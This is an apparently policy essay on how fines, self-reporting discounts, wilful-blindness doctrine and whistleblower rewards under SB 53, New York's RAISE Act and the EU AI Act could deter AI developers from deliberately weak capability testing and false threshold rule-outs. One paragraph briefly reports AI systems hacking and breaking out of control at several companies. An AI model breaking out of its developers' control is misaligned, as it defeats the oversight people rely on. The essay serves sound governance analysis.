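Suppose a developer takes in $17 billion a quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model adds 1% to revenue, launching it a week earlier is worth about $13 million. The 1% is an assumption. A minor update might add nothing, and a model that permanently wins customers from a competitor could add much more.

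| Law | Maximum fine for this developer | Length of early launch that would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | About 13 hours |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | About 13 hours, then 39 hours |
| EU | About $2 billion, if last year's revenue was similar | About three years |

These figures assume that the developer is certain to pay. If the enforcer notices half of all cases and proves a fifth of those, as in the earlier example, the chance of paying is only 10%, and deterring a four-week head start worth $52 million takes a fine of more than $520 million.

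The EU's maximum is high enough, but it depends on the preceding year's turnover, and frontier developers grow quickly. If this developer took in only $10 billion the year before, the limit falls to $300 million. With a 10% chance of paying, the expected fine is $30 million, which is less than the gain. The Commission must also consider an infringement's gravity and duration, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence.

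The example leaves out several things. Revenue isn't profit, so the real gain is smaller. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, and a court might count each day separately. Fines for a week of violations could then reach $7 million in California, still less than the $13 million gain, but $19 million in New York. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost more than any of these fines. If the model brings in 20% of revenue and a quarter of its sales are in the EU, each week off the EU market costs about $65 million. Damage to the company's reputation could cost even more, but, like the fine, it happens only if somebody finds out about the violation.

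American legislators considered higher fines and rejected them. Late changes to California's SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A fine based on the gain would work for a company of any size. New York's criminal law already lets courts fine a corporation up to three times what it gained from an offence, according to the New York State Senate's *Myrie Bill Increasing Corporate Penalties Signed Into Law*. For the four-week head start, the maximum would be about $157 million. A fine of three times the gain deters an offence if the chance of paying it is above one in three. If the chance is one in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain. But to calculate the gain, a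 court would have to estimate when the developer would have launched if it had tested properly.

### What counts as an offence

SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have the same bans. (Smaller frontier developers are under the first ban too, but California's penalty section covers only large ones, so the law sets no fine for a small developer that lies.)

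Weak testing rarely produces a false statement, because a developer that barely tested its model can still truthfully report a low score. An attorney general would have to argue that the report is misleading by omission. A law could make the case easier to prove by requiring the declaration METR proposes, that the testers know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. One message from an engineer about a better scaffold might be enough to show that the declaration was false.

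SB 53 makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so the exception doesn't protect a team that sincerely but carelessly concluded that its model was below a threshold, and the state doesn't have to prove that anybody lied. This matters because wishful thinking is probably more common than fraud. But it is hard to show that a test was unreasonable when the field has no agreed standard for eliciting a model's capabilities, and the developer will find an expert who thinks three days of testing were enough.

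California's SB 53 makes it a separate offence for a developer to break its own framework, with no good-faith exception. If the framework promised at least 30 staff-days of elicitation for each threshold and the developer's records show only six, the developer has broken it, whatever its motive. Few frameworks make commitments this specific. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, quoted by Nolan on the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, described SB 53 as requiring developers to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it.

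It is hard to prove that a developer intentionally made a test weak. Suppose two engineers spent three days on a biology test and missed an obvious improvement. They may have been told not to find it, or they may have been short of time because of a launch date, a broken server and a colleague on leave. The best evidence is behavior that these problems wouldn't explain, such as using a scaffold in every test except the one near a threshold, or stopping as soon as the score fell below the cutoff.

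The EU's standard is easier for the regulator to meet, because the Commission can fine a developer that infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently". It can also fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A list of test runs that left out the highest scores would count as incomplete.

### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

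An enforcer that can rarely prove gaming has good reason to want confessions. In 1994, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that it can get them without weakening deterrence. Suppose an offender who stays silent pays a fine F with probability p, while one who confesses pays a smaller fine r for certain. Confessing is cheaper if

r < p × F

If the enforcer sets r just below p × F, offenders confess. Breaking the law still costs them almost as much as before, so the number of offenders won't rise. The enforcer saves the cost of investigating those who confess, and it can deal with the harm sooner.

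When detection is unlikely, the discount for self-reporting has to be very large. If a developer that stays silent has a 10% chance of paying a $2 billion fine, its expected fine is $200 million, so the reduced fine has to be below that. A developer that considers only money would not report itself if the fine were halved to $1 billion.

Competition authorities have the most experience with such discounts. Since 1993, the first company to reveal a cartel to the US Department of Justice before an investigation begins has automatically escaped criminal prosecution. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. In a 2009 study of two decades of US cartel cases, Nathan Miller found that discoveries jumped when the policy began and later fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with the policy first exposing cartels and then discouraging new ones. But each member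 of a cartel fears that another will confess first. A developer that conceals a bad rule-out has no such partner, though its employees might report it.

The EPA's policy is a closer parallel, because a polluter usually acts alone. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. It can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the law. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance, though companies that volunteer may have been improving anyway. They had found earlier that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection, so reduced fines seem to work best alongside a credible threat of inspection. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico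 (2004) found that most of the violations companies disclosed were minor, often involving paperwork.

Now suppose a developer ruled out a biological threshold in March and discovers in June, with a better scaffold, that it was wrong. If it reports this, it pays the reduced fine and also has to adopt safeguards, at a cost of D. If it stays silent, it pays for the fine and the safeguards only if someone finds out. It therefore saves money by reporting only if

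r + D < p × (F + D)

If safeguards cost $20 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, even a complete amnesty (r = 0) is attractive only when the right-hand side exceeds $20 million, which requires a fine of more than $180 million. Under the American state laws, a developer that cares only about money would stay silent even if reporting carried no fine. Under the EU's maximum fine of about $2 billion, it would report as long as the reduced fine was below about $180 million.

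So leniency can't make up for weak penalties. It also has to exclude deliberate gaming, or a developer could launch four weeks early on a false rule-out, confess and keep the $52 million. The EPA's method of recovering the gain would prevent this. I expect recovering the gain would also discourage developers from reporting honest mistakes, so a regulator could waive recovery if the developer's records show that the March test met the standard at the time.

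SB 53 offers no discount for self-reporting, and it doesn't expressly require a developer to correct a statement that was reasonable when made. The March rule-out could stay on the company's website. But if the company repeated it in July, in one of the summaries about internal use that large developers send the state, it would be making a new statement that it no longer believed. A law should require a correction within a fixed time, perhaps 15 days, and give the discount only to developers that meet the deadline.

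Developers also disclose incidents for reasons other than money. The July attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar break-outs within days. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. These disclosures are encouraging, but an attack on another company is much harder to hide than a rule-out that only six engineers know to be wrong.

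### The incentive not to look

The developer in this example could have avoided its dilemma by never trying the better scaffold. If duties apply only to threshold crossings that a developer knows about, it can avoid those duties by not testing for crossings. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2012) analysed the same problem for dangerous products and found that forcing companies to disclose what they learn about risks can make them learn less.

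Suppose a test costs $2 million, the model has a 30% chance of having crossed the threshold, and the safeguards would cost $50 million. Testing then costs the developer $17 million on average (2 + 0.3 × 50), while not testing costs nothing.

**A duty to test** is the obvious remedy. A missing test is easy to notice, so the fine needs to be only a little above $17 million, but that is still several times the maximum American fine. Under SB 53, a developer has to test for a capability only if it has promised to in its own framework. A duty to test also doesn't ensure that the tests are good, and a developer that would rather not know about a capability will choose a test that is unlikely to detect it.

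A regulator can also **treat an untested capability as present**. The developer in the example would then pay $50 million for safeguards if it didn't test and $17 million on average if it did, so it would test. It would skip testing only if a test was almost certain to find the capability, and in that case the safeguards would be in place anyway. No one has to prove what the developer knew or intended. However, the regulator has to decide which capabilities need testing, because nobody can test for everything. The rule also has to cover inadequate tests, or a developer could avoid the safeguards by running a quick, weak one.

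Courts apply a doctrine called **wilful blindness** to people who avoid learning inconvenient facts. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the company as if it had known about the patent. Under the Court's test, the defendant must both believe that a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

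A developer would meet both conditions if a screening test suggested that a model had crossed a threshold and an executive cancelled the full test to avoid confirming it. It wouldn't meet them if it had never run the screening test. Nor would it if its staff were merely careless, since the Court said that recklessness and negligence aren't enough.

| Remedy | What the regulator has to show | How a developer could still avoid looking |
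|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | That a required test is missing | Run a weak test |
| Untested capability counts as present | Nothing, since the developer has to produce an adequate test | Argue that the capability isn't on the list |
| Wilful blindness | What the developer suspected, and that it deliberately avoided finding out | Never collect the first warning sign |

The second remedy should be the main one, because it makes ignorance a disadvantage for developers without requiring an investigation. The doctrine of wilful blindness is more useful for punishment, since it prevents an executive who cancelled a test from pleading ignorance.

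### What insiders can report

According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by a campaign group, California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers are the most promising of these for detecting under-elicitation, because the evidence is inside the company. An engineer might have a message asking the team to stop testing once the score was below the cutoff, the log of a discarded run that scored higher, or a product team's results with a better scaffold. An insider without documents can still tell an auditor which week's records to request.

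If tips raised the chance of noticing a case from 50% to 70%, and the chance of proving it once noticed from 20% to 60%, the overall chance of noticing and proving a case would rise from 10% to 42%.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

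Late amendments narrowed the whistleblower protection in California's AI law by limiting who is eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes the people who run threshold tests, but probably not a product engineer who knows about a better scaffold, or an outside contractor. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. The AI law's protection applies to reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside researchers.

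| Place | Special protection for AI whistleblowers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| California | Covered employees, who can sue over retaliation | None |
| New York | None in the RAISE Act | None |
| Illinois | Covered employees, who can also report to the state's emergency management agency | None |
| EU | The general whistleblower directive, which includes contractors and former staff | None required |

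Davis Wright Tremaine points out a gap in New York's whistleblower protections, though the state's general labour law protects many employees who report illegal conduct. Connecticut has adopted protections similar to California's, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Regulators in other fields pay whistleblowers for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives them 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and by 2024 it had paid out more than $2 billion. Under a similar scheme for car safety, a former Hyundai engineer received more than $24 million in 2021 for reporting that the company had been slow to recall faulty engines. His case is the closest to under-elicitation because it depended on technical knowledge that few outsiders had.

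Rewards seem to bring out more tips. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in the US. Employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries, though health care may differ in other ways too. In most cases where the employee's name was public, the employee reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed, which helps explain why protection alone isn't enough.

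A reward set as a percentage of the fine is large only if the fine is large. Thirty percent of California's $1 million fine is $300,000, which may be much less than a senior engineer would lose in shares by leaving. A single violation wouldn't qualify for a reward under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million. A state could instead pay a fixed amount, say $2 million, for information that overturns a developer's finding that its model is below a capability threshold. Rewards can also tempt people to wait until a violation has grown, so the amount should fall if the employee delays without good reason.

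Whistleblowers would also make self-reporting more attractive. If a company lost its penalty discount once an employee had gone to the regulator, managers who knew of a false rule-out would have a reason to report it quickly. This would recreate some of the pressure on cartel members to report before the others do.

### Harsher penalties and vaguer promises

Raising fines could backfire, because developers write many of the promises that the fines enforce and can weaken them. Suppose a framework contains 20 promises that an outsider could check, and each has a 2% chance of an accidental breach in a given year. The developer can expect 0.4 breaches a year. If the fine is $1 million per breach, the expected cost is $400,000 a year, which a large company may accept for the sake of its reputation. If the fine is $100 million, the expected cost is $40 million a year, and the company's lawyers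 will weaken the promises by replacing "we will" with "we may consider".

Nothing in SB 53 prevents this. A developer that materially changes its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could also disclose less, because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results, and encourages anything beyond that. A developer could lawfully cut a long system card to a few pages, leaving fewer details that anyone could call misleading.

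Developers could respond to a much higher fine for every breach of a framework by writing vaguer policies. That is a serious argument against such a fine, but a weaker one against higher fines for lying, destroying records or refusing an auditor access, because a developer can't escape those by writing a vaguer policy. The size of a fine should therefore depend on the type of conduct.

| Conduct | Suggested consequence |
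|---|---|
| Honest mistake that the developer reports promptly | Safeguards, but no fine |
| Honest mistake that an auditor finds | Safeguards and more frequent checks |
| Accidental breach of a promise that goes beyond the legal minimum | A correction and a small fine at most |
| Careless testing | A fine at least equal to the gain |
| Deliberately weak testing, false statements or concealment | A fine of several times the gain, and penalties for the executives responsible |

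The third row protects developers that promise more than they have to. The regulator should set the minimum. New York's law goes slightly further than California's, since it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's requires only a description. Singer and colleagues identify how much detail to demand as one of the choices still open in putting SB 53 into practice. If the required minimum included the test budget, the model version, every run and the reason for each exclusion, a developer would have to account for a weak test however vague the rest of its framework was.
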